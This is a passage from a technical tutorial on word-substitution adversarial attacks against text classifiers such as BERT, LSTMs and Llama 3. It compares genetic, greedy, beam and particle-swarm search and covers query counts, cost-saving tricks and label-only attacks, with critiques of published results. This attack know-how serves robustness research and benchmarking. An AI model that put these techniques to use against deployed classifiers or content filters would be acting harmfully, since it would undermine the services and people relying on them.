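Dividing each text's score by the total requires no tuning and makes a text's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its score. If a very confident classifier gives one text 0.01 and another 0.001, the first is ten times as likely to be chosen. A softmax at T = 0.3 depends on the difference between the scores, which is only 0.009, so it gives the two texts almost equal chances.

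Late in the search, the comparison reverses. Given texts scoring 0.45 and 0.40, plain division makes the better one 1.13 times as likely to be selected, while the softmax makes it 1.18 times as likely. In general, the softmax selects more strongly than plain division once fitness values exceed the temperature. An attacker who wants broad exploration early and stronger selection later has a reason to use the softmax, but against a very confident victim model, a temperature of 0.3 may be too high to provide much selection at the start.

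Mathai and colleagues use tournament selection, which compares candidate texts directly and makes the better one a parent. How much better it is has no effect on the selection.

### Crossover

The 2018 attack uses uniform crossover, which chooses between the parents separately at every position. Wang and colleagues instead use one-point crossover, which picks a random position and takes everything up to it from the first parent and everything after it from the second. They say this is closer to biological reproduction, but that alone is no reason to expect better attacks. In practice, one-point crossover is more likely to keep neighboring substitutions from the same parent together.

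In the worked example, "horrific" is at position 4 of parent A and "subdued" is at position 9 of parent B. Under uniform crossover, the child receives both with probability ½ × ½ = 25%. Under one-point crossover, the child receives both only if A is the first parent and the cut falls between the two words. A comes first half the time, and 5 of the 18 possible cuts fall between the words, so the probability is about 14%. One-point crossover is better at combining swaps from different parents only when the swaps are more than half the text apart.

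Single-point crossover is much better than uniform crossover at preserving one parent's substitutions. Under uniform crossover, a child keeps three particular substitutions from one parent with probability 12.5%, but a single cut rarely separates neighbouring words. This is useful when two adjacent substitutes read well only as a pair, which can happen because the language model may have accepted one in the context of the other.

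Wang and colleagues tested their version, the Improved Genetic Algorithm, on 200 correctly classified IMDB reviews per classifier. The first results column gives each classifier's accuracy under attack.

| Victim on IMDB | Attack | Accuracy left | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 2018 algorithm | 7.1% | 9.3% |
| Convolutional network | Improved version | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| LSTM | 2018 algorithm | 2.6% | 10.0% |
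| LSTM | Improved version | 0.9% | 5.3% |

With 200 reviews, the LSTM figures mean that the 2018 algorithm failed on about six reviews and the improved one on about two, a difference too small to mean much. The reduction in changed words is more convincing, and so is the result for the convolutional network, where failures fell from about sixteen to two. But Wang and colleagues changed the first generation, the crossover and the rule on repeated changes all at once, so we can't tell from their comparison how much one-point crossover contributed. The new rule on repeated changes also enlarges the search space, so some of the improvement may come from that rather than from better search.

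### Checking the child

Crossover can produce an unacceptable child from acceptable parents by combining substitutes that clash, as in "took a choice". The child can also exceed the cap on changed words. If two 18-word parents each have three substitutions, all at different positions, their child may inherit all six.

TextAttack can check the constraints after crossover. If the child fails, the software tries again up to 20 times and then uses one of the parents. The original implementation lacks this check, but Yoo and colleagues applied it so that every search method would work in the same search space. TextAttack's recipe for the 2018 attack turns the check off to match the published method, and OpenAttack has no such check.

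Skipping the check is faster, particularly with a slow language model, and gives crossover more freedom. The attacker can discard bad texts at the end, but the search may spend many generations improving a text that fails the final check. Alzantot and colleagues counted any result over the 20% cap as a failure, even though a different altered text within the cap might have worked. The check should be on for a fair comparison between methods.

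### Optimizing several objectives

The 2018 attack ranks texts by one number and leaves meaning to the filters. Mathai and colleagues instead give each text three scores:

- f₁ is the absolute change in the classifier's output from its output on the original text.
- f₂ measures how many words are the same and in the same position as in the original. For a text of n words with k replaced, it is (n − k)/(n + k).
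- f₃ is the cosine similarity between the InferSent vectors of the two texts.

One text dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. In the worked example, leaving f₃ aside, text A has f₁ = 0.131 and f₂ = 17/19 ≈ 0.895. Text C has the same f₂ but f₁ = 0.047, so A dominates C. The child with two changes has f₁ = 0.318 and f₂ = 0.80. It fools the classifier more than A does but resembles the original less, so neither dominates the other and the search can keep both.

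The rest follows NSGA-2, a standard algorithm for problems with several objectives. It fills the 64 places in the next generation from both parents and children, starting with texts that no other text dominates. Among texts that rank equally, a crowding measure favours those whose scores differ from the others, which keeps the population varied. The search runs for up to 60 steps. At the end, Mathai and colleagues choose one text by multiplying f₂ by f₃ and dividing by a penalty for unnatural language.

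This way, the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance how much similarity to trade for a higher score. However, no altered text can dominate the original, because the original has perfect similarity, and none can dominate some barely altered texts that will never change the label. Part of the population is therefore always far from success.

Using an absolute change in f₁ is another weakness, because it can reward a swap that moves the probability the wrong way. Suppose the classifier gives a negative review a probability of 0.45 for "positive". A swap that lowers this to 0.05 gets f₁ = 0.40, while one that raises it to 0.55 and flips the label gets only 0.10. The problem is small when the classifier starts out very confident, because the probability then has little room to move the wrong way.

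Mathai and colleagues attacked three LSTM-based classifiers on each of two test sets. They compared their method with DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. The table shows success rates averaged over the three classifiers. The averages in the first two rows are calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word swaps from word vectors | 39.3% | 22.4% |
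| Word swaps from a trained rewriting network | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| Rewriting network plus typing errors | 65.67% | 36.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 43.93% | 18.1% |

The paper's headline figures, 65.67% and 36.45%, are for the version that also adds typing errors. With only vector-based word swaps, the method did worse than DeepWordBug on SST-2 and slightly better on IMDB. Much of the headline advantage therefore comes from the typing errors and the rewriting network. The experiment didn't include a single-objective version, so it doesn't show what the three scores add.

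### Counting the queries

The number of queries follows from the settings. This is arithmetic, since Alzantot and colleagues report running times rather than query counts. With a population of 60 and 4 candidates per call to Perturb, the first generation needs 60 × 4 = 240 queries. Each later round of breeding makes 59 children and needs 59 × 4 = 236. If the attacker stores the scores that Perturb has already obtained, a full run of 20 generations needs

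240 + 20 × 236 = 4,960 queries,

or about 5,000. If the attacker instead scores all 60 members again at the start of each generation, this adds 20 × 60 = 1,200 and brings the total to 6,160, or about 6,200. A real classifier normally gives the same text the same score each time, so the extra 1,200 queries provide no information.

Implementation details change these totals. TextAttack queries each child once after crossover, before mutating it, which adds up to 1,180 queries. It also tries another word whenever a swap doesn't help, so a stalled search can use many more queries than the formula gives. OpenAttack scores the current text again alongside its candidates in every call to Perturb, but its default population is only 20, and with 4 candidates per word a full run takes 2,400 queries.

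Measured averages are of the same order of magnitude. Yoo and colleagues ran the genetic search against BERT with a population of 60 and at most 20 generations.

| Source of substitutes | Yelp reviews | MR sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 5,098 | 516 |
| WordNet | 8,257 | 1,063 |
| HowNet | 11,015 | 1,670 |

The close match at 5,098 is partly a coincidence, because these averages include searches that succeeded early and the number of candidates per word differs from the 4 assumed above. HowNet needs the most queries because it offers the most candidates, and Perturb tests them all. Yoo and colleagues allowed each word to change only once, so the sentences in MR probably run out of words to change, which would explain why they need far fewer queries.

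The most direct way to save queries is to reduce the population and the number of generations. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) uses a genetic search to change a model's explanation rather than its label. Because of limited computing power, the search used a population of 10 and ran for 10 generations. Even at this size, it took about 250% more time per text than a greedy search.

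### The 2018 experiment

Alzantot and colleagues tested their attack on a 128-unit LSTM trained on IMDB. The model's accuracy of 90% was close to the best at the time. They sampled 1,000 test reviews that the model classified correctly and applied the 100-word limit and the 20% cap. For comparison, they ran Perturb repeatedly on a single text, without a population or crossover.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
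|---|---|---|
| Repeated Perturb | 52% | 19% |
| Genetic search | 97% | 14.7% |

A successful genetic attack took 43.5 seconds on average on one graphics processor. The team also asked volunteers to judge the altered reviews, tried retraining the classifier on altered texts, and ran the attack on a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

In one example, the classifier labeled a review negative with 78% confidence. The review included the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier then labeled the review positive with 59.8% confidence. In another example, the attack flipped a positive label by changing "quite honestly" to "utterly frankly" and "probably" to "presumably", though none of these words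 expresses an opinion of the film. A third review's label flipped after only one change, from "trite" to "petty", but the classifier's confidence in the correct label had been just 50.53%.

The comparison with repeated Perturb shows that the population helped, but the genetic search could use far more queries. In a 100-word review, repeated Perturb can make 20 changes before it reaches the cap, which takes about 80 queries at 4 candidates each, while the genetic search may use thousands. Some of the genetic search's advantage could come from having more attempts, and restarting Perturb 60 times would have been a fairer test. Repeated Perturb also picks words partly at random, so beating it doesn't show that a genetic search beats methods that choose their words carefully.

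### Recognizing a failing search

An attacker who records a few numbers in each generation can usually see why a search isn't working.

The population can fill up with almost identical texts. The attacker can detect this by counting distinct texts or by averaging the number of positions at which pairs of members differ. Crossover between identical parents returns the same text, so only mutation still makes progress, and the search amounts to applying Perturb repeatedly with extra computation.

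Strong selection causes this by drawing the same few parents repeatedly. OpenAttack adds to it by leaving a text unchanged when the chosen word has no helpful substitute, and TextAttack does so by copying a parent when crossover keeps failing the constraints. A higher softmax temperature, a larger population or a more varied first generation can help.

**Stalled fitness.** Because the search carries over its best text, the highest fitness never falls. If it stays level for several generations, the search may have reached a local optimum, a text that no single permitted swap improves even though a combination of swaps might. TextAttack can stop the search when fitness stalls to save the remaining queries, but this option is off by default.

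Wang and colleagues let the search replace the same word repeatedly, up to a fixed number of times, and also restore the original word. TextAttack's version of their attack sets the limit at five. Allowing these changes can help the search escape a local optimum, but the text's meaning may drift.

**The modification cap.** Under uniform crossover, a child inherits on average as many changes as its parents have, and mutation then adds up to one more. If it always adds one, a typical text has about g + 1 changes after g rounds of breeding. An 18-word text with a cap of 3 therefore reaches the cap after two rounds, and a 100-word review with a cap of 20 reaches it after about 19. After that, more generations help little unless the attacker raises the cap or lets the search undo changes. A sign of this problem is that the best text is at the cap but the classifier still labels it correctly.

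The search often keeps substitutions that don't help, because it selects only for fitness and not for fewer changes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the 2018 algorithm changed "worst" to "hardest" and "scary" to "terrifying", but their own attack flipped the review's classification with only the first change.

*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) removes such changes by repeating the search. After each success, its method restores the original word at the position that matters least and reruns the genetic algorithm on the remaining positions. When a search fails, it returns the last text that worked. Each round removes one change but requires another search. Another method uses fewer queries, one per changed word. It undoes each change in turn and keeps the original word if the label stays wrong, but it can't look for different substitutes that would flip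 the label with fewer changes, as a new search can.

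## Choosing between genetic search and other search methods

A full run of the 2018 genetic attack takes about 5,000 queries per text. Greedy searches often flip the label with a few hundred queries or fewer, while particle swarm search flips more labels but usually needs more queries. The best choice depends on the text's length, the number of substitutes per word and the number of queries the attacker can make.

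### Greedy search and beam search

Greedy search tests every permitted substitute at every position and keeps only the altered text that scores highest for the wrong label. It repeats this from that text until the label flips or no replaceable words remain.

Suppose that in the invented 18-word review from the worked example, only "terrible", "dull", "good" and "plot" have a substitute, one each. Greedy search tests four texts and keeps "horrific", then tests three and keeps "subdued", then tests two and keeps "great". The label flips after 9 queries.

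Beam search keeps the best b texts after each round, where b is the beam width. Greedy search is beam search with a width of 1. A wider beam can recover from a poor first choice, but each round takes up to b times as much computation.

Greedy search in order of word importance, the method TextFooler uses, needs fewer queries because it ranks the words only once, at the start. The attacker deletes each word in turn, or replaces it with an unknown-word token, and records how much the score changes. The search then goes through the words from most to least important, tries the substitutes for each one and keeps the best.

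The ranking measures the effect of deleting a word, which may differ from the effect of replacing it. In the example, deleting "good" makes the review look more negative. If the attacker ranks words by how much their deletion raises the wrong label's score, "good" comes last, behind "plot", whose deletion has no effect. The search then changes "terrible", "dull" and "plot", reaches its three-word cap at a score of 0.401 and fails. A variant called PWWS reduces this problem by multiplying each word's importance by the gain from its best substitute, but it has to test all the substitutes first.

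### Particle swarm search

Like genetic search, particle swarm search works on a population of texts, called particles. Instead of combining parent texts to produce new ones, it changes each particle by copying in words from the best version that particle has reached so far and from the best text that any particle has reached.

The method comes from problems with continuous numbers, where a particle has a position and a velocity. Zang and colleagues adapted it to words. They start with 60 copies of the text, each with one random substitution, and give every word position d in every copy a random velocity between −1 and 1. In each round they update the velocity by

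v_d ← ω · v_d + (1 − ω) · [I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)].

Here x_d is the current word, p_d is the word in the particle's own best text, and g_d is the word in the swarm's best text. I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, so the old velocity gradually counts for less.

The particle then moves in three steps:

1. With a probability that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, it moves towards its own best text. If it does, each word changes to the word in that text with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−v_d)).
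2. With a probability that rises from 0.2 to 0.8, it moves towards the swarm's best text in the same way.
3. It mutates with probability max(0, 1 − 2m), where m is the share of words already changed. A text with 10% of its words changed mutates 80% of the time, and one with 25% changed mutates half the time.

Particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the best text later.

The signs in the printed formula look reversed. Suppose ω is 0.8, a word's velocity is 0 and the word differs from both best texts. The bracketed term is −2, so the new velocity is −0.4 and the chance of copying the better word is 40%. If the word already matches both best texts, the chance is 60%, but copying changes nothing. Copying is therefore less likely when it would change the text. Swapping the signs of I would make particles move towards good texts, as Zang and colleagues intend.

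### What each method costs

Yoo and colleagues give formulas for how the number of queries grows, where W is the number of words, T the number of substitutes per word, p the population size and g the number of generations. The last two columns below apply the procedures to two invented texts with 4 substitutes per word. They assume that the search runs to the end without succeeding early, and that the two population methods use a population of 60 texts and run for 20 generations.

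| Search | Growth | 20 words, 4 changes | 100 words, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, importance order | W × T | 36 | 180 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 296 | 7,240 |
| Beam, width 8 | 8 × W² × T | 1,808 | 55,120 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 4,960 | 4,960 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 96,000 | 480,000 |

Real searches usually need fewer queries, because many succeed early and many words have few substitutes. Greedy and beam search test every remaining word in each round, and longer texts tend to need more rounds, so their query counts grow with the square of the length. Genetic search tests the substitutes of only one word per child, so its query count hardly depends on length. By comparison, that count is high for a single sentence and moderate for a long review. Particle swarm search uses the most queries because, in the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, each particle scores the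 substitutes at every position before it picks one mutation.

### Comparing methods fairly

Looser substitution rules make any search succeed more often, and a new attack usually has its own substitution rules as well as its own search method. Yoo and colleagues give the example of TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues compared with the 2018 genetic attack. The two attacks searched different spaces because TextFooler filters altered texts by sentence similarity, while the 2018 attack filters them with a language model.

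They consider the comparison by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) worse. That paper, *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, describes an attack that proposes random edits and accepts each with a probability that depends on the new text's fluency and the victim classifier's score for the wrong label. On SNLI's sentence pairs, the score-based version succeeded on 86.6% of texts with an average of 682 queries, compared with 76.8% and 972 queries for the 2018 genetic attack.

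However, the new attack did not require replacements to keep the meaning. One of its successes changed "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". The other sentence in the pair describes a man with a microphone in front of his mouth, so the changed sentence no longer follows from it, and the classifier was right to change its answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting word distance. On IMDB, they forbade changes to opinion words and negations. The score-based version and the genetic attack both succeeded on 98.7% of those reviews, but the first used 1,372 queries and the second 1,428, so almost all of the new attack's advantage disappeared.

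Comparisons between search methods also need to account for the query budget, because almost any search improves with more attempts. A method that flips 5% more labels with ten times the queries may not be better.

### The benchmark of Yoo and colleagues

Yoo and colleagues ran all the searches above under the same rules. They took substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet. For each source they required matching parts of speech and a similarity score of at least 0.9, excluded stop words and let each word change only once. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 MR sentences, and BERT alone on 1,000 SNLI pairs. These five combinations of model and dataset, each tested with three sources of substitutes, make 15 settings.

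The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp with embedding substitutes. The query counts are averages over successful attacks. The shares of changed words are calculated only from the reviews that every method flipped.

| Search | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% |
| Greedy, importance by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 6.9% |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% |
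| Beam, width 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 | 3.3% |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% |

Plain greedy search flipped more labels than genetic search with about a sixth of the queries, and changed fewer words. Beam search with a width of 8 used slightly more queries than genetic search, and its success rate was 5 points higher. Importance-ordered search reached about 90% of genetic search's success rate with under 4% of the queries. Particle swarm search had the highest success rate but used roughly four times as many queries as genetic search.

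Genetic search had a higher success rate than the width-8 beam in only one of the 15 settings, against the LSTM on MR with embedding substitutes. The rates there were 39.0% and 38.6%, a difference of two sentences out of 500. The two methods tied in two settings, and the beam had the higher rate in the other 12. Genetic search also used more queries than the beam in 11 of the 15 settings.

Yoo and colleagues conclude that genetic search often does worse than simple greedy methods. Their figures support this for long texts, where plain greedy search had the higher success rate in five of the six Yelp settings. On short texts, however, genetic search beat plain greedy search in all nine settings with MR or SNLI. The advantage was usually small, and genetic search always needed many more queries. Against BERT on MR with WordNet substitutes, genetic search flipped 65.6% of sentences with an average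 of 1,063 queries, while greedy search flipped 59.4% with 69. Beam search with a width of 8 flipped 65.8% with 303, so an attacker can improve on greedy search with far fewer queries than genetic search needs.

Particle swarm search gained most on Yelp. Across all settings, it gained an average of 1.2 percentage points over the width-8 beam but used 6.3 times as many queries, not counting one outlier.

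The search methods rank differently when the query budget is small. On Yelp and MR, importance-ordered search flips many labels within its first few queries, and greedy and beam search overtake it only later. Genetic and particle swarm search lag behind. When the budget is smaller still, trying words in random order can work better than ranking them by importance, because ranking takes one query per word before the attack begins. An attacker with 100 queries couldn't finish ranking the words in a 150-word review.

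Importance ordering works less well when words have many substitutes and the text is short. Against BERT on MR with HowNet substitutes, ordering by deletion flipped 53.6% of sentences, while plain greedy search flipped 78.6%. Ordering by PWWS flipped 73.6% but used 205 queries, almost as many as greedy search's 214. Across the 15 settings, the success rate of PWWS was on average 2.5 points lower than that of greedy search, and PWWS used more queries in eight of them. Yoo and colleagues therefore see little reason to use PWWS.

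They recommend beam search for inputs of a sentence or two, importance-ordered search for longer ones, and beam or particle swarm search when the attacker wants the highest success rate on long texts regardless of the computation required. They don't recommend genetic search for any of these cases.

The benchmark may be too strict to show which method is best at finding substitutions, though it can still compare how many queries they use. Against BERT on MR with embedding substitutes, beam search, genetic search and particle swarm search all flipped exactly 21.8% of sentences. Probably few sentences had a working substitution under such strict limits, and all three methods found most of those that did. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that the standard tasks in TextAttack are too easy and too strictly constrained for useful research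 on search. In their tests, simple rules that choose among a word's nearest neighbours without querying the victim achieved substantial success rates with about a tenth of the queries.

### Why Zang and colleagues found otherwise

Zang and colleagues report much better results for genetic search. They combined each search method with each source of substitutes and attacked an LSTM and BERT, using 1,000 texts per test set. These are their success rates for two of the three sources.

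| Victim and substitutes | IMDB: genetic | IMDB: greedy | IMDB: swarm | SST-2: genetic | SST-2: greedy | SST-2: swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, embeddings | 86.9% | 80.9% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.0% | 78.5% |
| LSTM, WordNet | 95.5% | 87.2% | 98.7% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| BERT, embeddings | 87.5% | 62.5% | 93.6% | 66.2% | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| BERT, WordNet | 92.9% | 73.0% | 96.2% | 78.4% | 64.6% | 80.9% |

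On IMDB, genetic search beat greedy search in every case, including by 25 points against BERT with embedding substitutes. On the short sentences of SST-2, it did better than greedy search against BERT but slightly worse against the LSTM. It also did worse against the LSTM on SNLI, with 51.4% to greedy search's 57.7% when using WordNet substitutes.

Much of the conflict with the benchmark comes from different uses of the word "greedy". Zang and colleagues used the importance-ordered search that Yoo and colleagues test as PWWS, and didn't test plain greedy search or beam search. In the benchmark, genetic search had a higher success rate than PWWS in 14 of 15 settings. Both studies therefore show that genetic search usually flips more labels than an importance-ordered search. The benchmark also shows that plain greedy search and beam search can match or beat genetic search with fewer queries.

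Zang and colleagues compared genetic and particle swarm search by giving both methods 60 texts and 20 rounds, and found that the swarm's lead grew when they reduced either number. But they did not measure queries, and a round of swarm search can use many more than a round of genetic search, so the two methods may not have had equal query budgets. In the Yelp test above, the swarm used about four times as many queries as genetic search with the same settings.

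The table leaves out HowNet because the success rates reported for HowNet with genetic search appear to be copied from the row for embeddings with particle swarm search. The percentages of words changed do differ between the two. On IMDB against the LSTM, for example, HowNet with genetic search changed 5.3% of words and embeddings with particle swarm search changed 7.0%. This suggests that Zang and colleagues ran the experiment and that only the success rates are wrong. According to a catalogue record, they corrected an unspecified typo in the online version after the conference version. The repeated row is in the online version, so anyone who wants to cite those rates should first compare them with the conference version.

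### When a population should pay

A population helps only if the search has to pass through texts that don't yet look promising. This never happens with an additive classifier like the one in the worked example. For such a classifier, greedy search finds the best text for any given number of changes, so genetic search can at best match it.

Greedy search also does well under a weaker condition. Suppose that substitutions never lower the score and that each one helps less the more words the attacker has already changed, a property called submodularity. A standard result then guarantees that, if each word has one substitute, greedy search achieves at least 63% of the largest gain possible with the same number of changes. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy search performs almost as well as methods that need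 more computation.

In the opposite case, two substitutions work only together. Suppose a review scores 0.30 for the wrong label and has ten replaceable words, each with one substitute. The attacker may change up to four words. Eight of the substitutions have no effect. Substitution A alone lowers the score to 0.28 and B alone lowers it to 0.27, but together they raise it to 0.55 and flip the label.

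A greedy search that stops when no substitution improves the score ends immediately. The version that Yoo and colleagues describe takes the best available substitution even if the score falls, so it would find the pair if A and B were the only choices. Here it uses all four changes on substitutions with no effect. A beam search of width 8 keeps the eight harmless texts and drops both A and B. With a width of 9, it also keeps A, adds B in the next round and succeeds.

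The 2018 genetic search has a good chance of success. In a first generation of 60, about six texts contain A and about six contain B. Since selection is proportional to fitness, a text at 0.28 is almost as likely to become a parent as one at 0.30. On average, about 1.3 of the 59 children in the next generation have both substitutions, which gives roughly a 70% chance that at least one does. Crossover produces only about a fifth of these children. More often, a child inherits one substitution and mutation adds the other. The population helps here mainly by keeping slightly worse texts available for further changes.

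The versions in TextAttack and OpenAttack would miss the pair. They accept only improvements, so A and B would never enter the population.

Even in this example, the attacker could have tested all 45 pairs of substitutions. This becomes impractical for longer texts, since 100 words with 4 substitutes each give 79,200 pairs. A genetic search would also sample only a small share of these, so it gains an advantage only when many combinations flip the classifier.

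It isn't clear how often greedy search misses successful substitutions in real classifiers, but the benchmark gives some indication. For BERT on MR with HowNet substitutes, widening the beam from 1 (greedy search) to 8 raised the success rate only from 78.6% to 81.2%, so greedy search had missed little. On Yelp with WordNet substitutes, greedy search succeeded 63.2% of the time, beam search 67.3%, and particle swarm search 74.9%. Broader search seems to help more on long reviews, although the 2018 genetic algorithm reached only 62.1%, slightly below greedy search.

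### Saving queries

Some of the queries in a search are unnecessary because the search ignores the results of earlier ones. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) present two ways to reuse those results, both of which work with greedy or genetic search. They estimate that an attacker who sends 1,000 queries of 500 characters each to a commercial service would pay $0.50 to $1 for one adversarial example. They add that so many similar requests would look suspicious.

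The first technique learns which words to attack. The attacker records every query and whether the label flipped, then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each word a weight. In the next review, the attacker starts with the words with the highest weights instead of deleting words one by one. The second technique chooses substitutes within a single review. When a substitution lowers the victim's confidence in the true label, the attacker records the direction from the old word to the new one in the vector space. For the next word, the attacker tests only neighbours that lie in a similar direction.

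With both techniques, the average number of queries for a genetic attack on BERT with IMDB reviews fell from 6,493 to 212. BERT's accuracy after the attack also fell, from 45.7% to 13.6%, while the share of changed words rose from 4.9% to 7.6%.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the figures for the original genetic attack come from the BERT-Attack paper, while Li and Yang ran their own version with different settings. They used a population of about 5 instead of 60, up to about 140 generations instead of 20, and 30 neighbours per word instead of 8. A generation of 5 texts with 5 candidates each needs only 25 queries, so 212 queries cover eight or nine generations. The small population alone could account for much of the reduction in queries, and the additional neighbours for some of the success. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from those of the two techniques.

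Their greedy results are easier to interpret because they ran the original TextFooler code themselves. On IMDB, the average number of queries fell from 1,134 to 404, while the remaining accuracy was almost the same (13.6% and 13.4%) and the share of words changed was the same. Most of the reduction came from the learned word ranking, which alone lowered the average to 430. An attacker needs many texts to benefit, because the model starts with no data to learn from.

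In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) use fewer queries to find the important words. Their hybrid method deletes large segments rather than single words, picks the segment whose removal lowers the victim model's confidence most and divides it again. Once a segment contains less than 10% of the text, the method tests its words individually. One version starts by deleting whole sentences.

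On IMDB against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the sentence-based version cut the average number of queries by 15%, from 425 to 362. The success rate fell from 99% to 98%, and the share of changed words rose from 7% to 9%. Belde and colleagues report a headline reduction of 25.82%, but their example, a fall from 484 queries to 362, uses an older method that repeatedly halves the text as the baseline. That method needed more queries than word-by-word deletion in this test, possibly because deleting each word once ranks all the words, while halving finds only one at a time.

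The number of queries saved also depends on the model being attacked. Against Llama 3, a much larger language model, the sentence-based versions took more queries (436 to 459) than word-by-word deletion (430). The best combination of methods took 415.

The 2018 genetic attack has no ranking stage, so the hybrid method can't directly shorten the attack. An attacker could use a quick ranking to decide which words to mutate first. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier genetic attack of this kind, which ranks words by the effect of deleting them and builds its first generation from texts with the most influential words replaced.

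### The 2026 genetic attack

Singh and colleagues report that their genetic attack, GAversary, is far more effective than BAE and A2T. A2T ranks words by gradient and replaces them using counter-fitted vectors.

| Victim and original accuracy | Attack | Accuracy left | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 76.8% | BAE | 27.6% | 12.9% | 59 |
| | A2T | 44.3% | 13.7% | 16 |
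| | GAversary | 5.8% | 21.4% | 92 |
| BERT, 84.2% | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| | A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| | GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

Against BERT, the accuracy figures correspond to success rates of about 77% for GAversary, 57% for BAE and 29% for A2T. The methods ranked in the same order against an LSTM, and against all three victim models when the task was classifying news articles by topic.

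These results don't show that genetic search caused the gap. BAE's substitutes have to match parts of speech and pass a strict sentence-similarity test, while GAversary has neither constraint. GAversary also changed about four words in an average MR sentence, compared with fewer than three for BAE. The three attacks choose from different substitutes too, so they differ in search method, candidate words and constraints. The looser constraints alone could explain a large part of the gap.

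Singh and colleagues also didn't run the 2018 genetic attack or its faster version, the two published methods most similar to GAversary, although TextAttack, the software they built GAversary in, includes both. Without that test, it isn't clear whether choosing substitutes based on the surrounding words works better than the older way of choosing them.

GAversary's population size is given as 60 in the text but 20 in the table of settings, and the reported query counts look too low for either. Each first-generation text is made with five mutations, and each mutation queries the victim to choose among several candidate words. A population of 20 therefore takes 100 mutations, and more than 100 queries, before the first round of breeding, while a population of 60 takes 300 mutations. Yet the reported average for a complete attack on the convolutional network is 92 queries. The count may leave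 out the queries made during mutation and include only one for each finished text, in which case 92 queries would cover between four and five populations of 20. If so, GAversary uses considerably more queries than reported, and the comparison with BAE understates the difference.

A more informative experiment would run greedy search, beam search and the 2018 algorithm with the same context-based substitutes, cap on changed words and query budget as GAversary. TextAttack makes this fairly easy, because a user can replace the search method without changing the rest of the attack.

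## Attacking classifiers that return only a label

The usual fitness is useless with label-only access, because the attacker can't tell a text that is close to flipping from one that isn't. In the earlier worked example, the search chose parents by comparing the scores of texts A to D, which ranged from 0.083 to 0.214, but an attacker who sees only labels would get "negative" for all four.

If the fitness is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, every text in the first generation normally has a fitness of 0. Dividing each text's fitness by the total then means dividing by zero, while a softmax gives every text the same chance of becoming a parent. Perturb also can't rank its candidate substitutes. The search becomes a series of random substitutions that ends only if one of them flips the label.

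### Starting from a text that has already flipped

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, reverse the order of the work. They first get a wrong label by changing as many words as it takes, up to a limit, and then bring the text back towards the original. The search looks for the altered text X′ that solves

maximize Sim(X, X′) subject to F(X′) ≠ F(X),

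where F is again the classifier and Sim is a sentence-similarity score like the one some attacks use as a filter. The attacker computes Sim without querying the victim, and it takes many values, so it can rank the population. The victim's label only decides whether a text may stay in it.

The attack has three stages:

1. **Random start.** Pick 30% of the positions at random. Replace the word at each one with a random choice from its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, after removing those with a different part of speech. Stop as soon as the label flips. If it never does, the attack fails.
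2. **Restoring words.** Put each original word back on its own and note whether the label stays wrong. Rank the restorations that pass by the similarity they give, and apply them in that order until one would lose the flip.
3. **Genetic search.** Make the first generation by mutating the remaining text once at each position that still differs from the original. Then repeat selection, crossover and mutation for up to 100 generations, with a population of 30.

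Mutation restores the original word if the label stays wrong. Otherwise it tries every synonym of that word and, among those that keep the label wrong, picks the one that gives the highest similarity. Selection uses a softmax of similarity, and crossover is uniform. The search discards children that the victim labels correctly or that are less similar than the best text so far, and it carries that best text over unchanged.

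Two of these choices limit how much the search can gain from keeping a population. The softmax has no temperature parameter, so a text with a similarity of 0.90 is only about 1.1 times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.80. All children in a generation also come from the same two parents, whereas the 2018 attack draws a new pair for each child. If the parents differ at two positions, crossover can produce only four different texts.

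### A worked example

The same invented classifier can illustrate these stages. The review is still "The plot was terrible and the acting was dull, but the music was good and the cast tried", and the label is positive when the word weights sum to more than 0. The attacker can also replace "terrible" with "harsh" (weight −0.2) and "dull" with "muted" (weight 0.2). Suppose each substitution lowers the similarity by a fixed amount: 0.01 for "storyline", 0.02 for "great", 0.03 for "horrific", 0.05 for "subdued", 0.08 for "harsh" and 0.09 for "muted". The attacker sees the last two columns of the table but not the sum.

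| Text | Sum s | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.4 | negative | 1.00 |
| Random start: "storyline", "great", "harsh", "muted" | 1.3 | positive | 0.80 |
| After restoring "plot" and "good" | 0.8 | positive | 0.83 |
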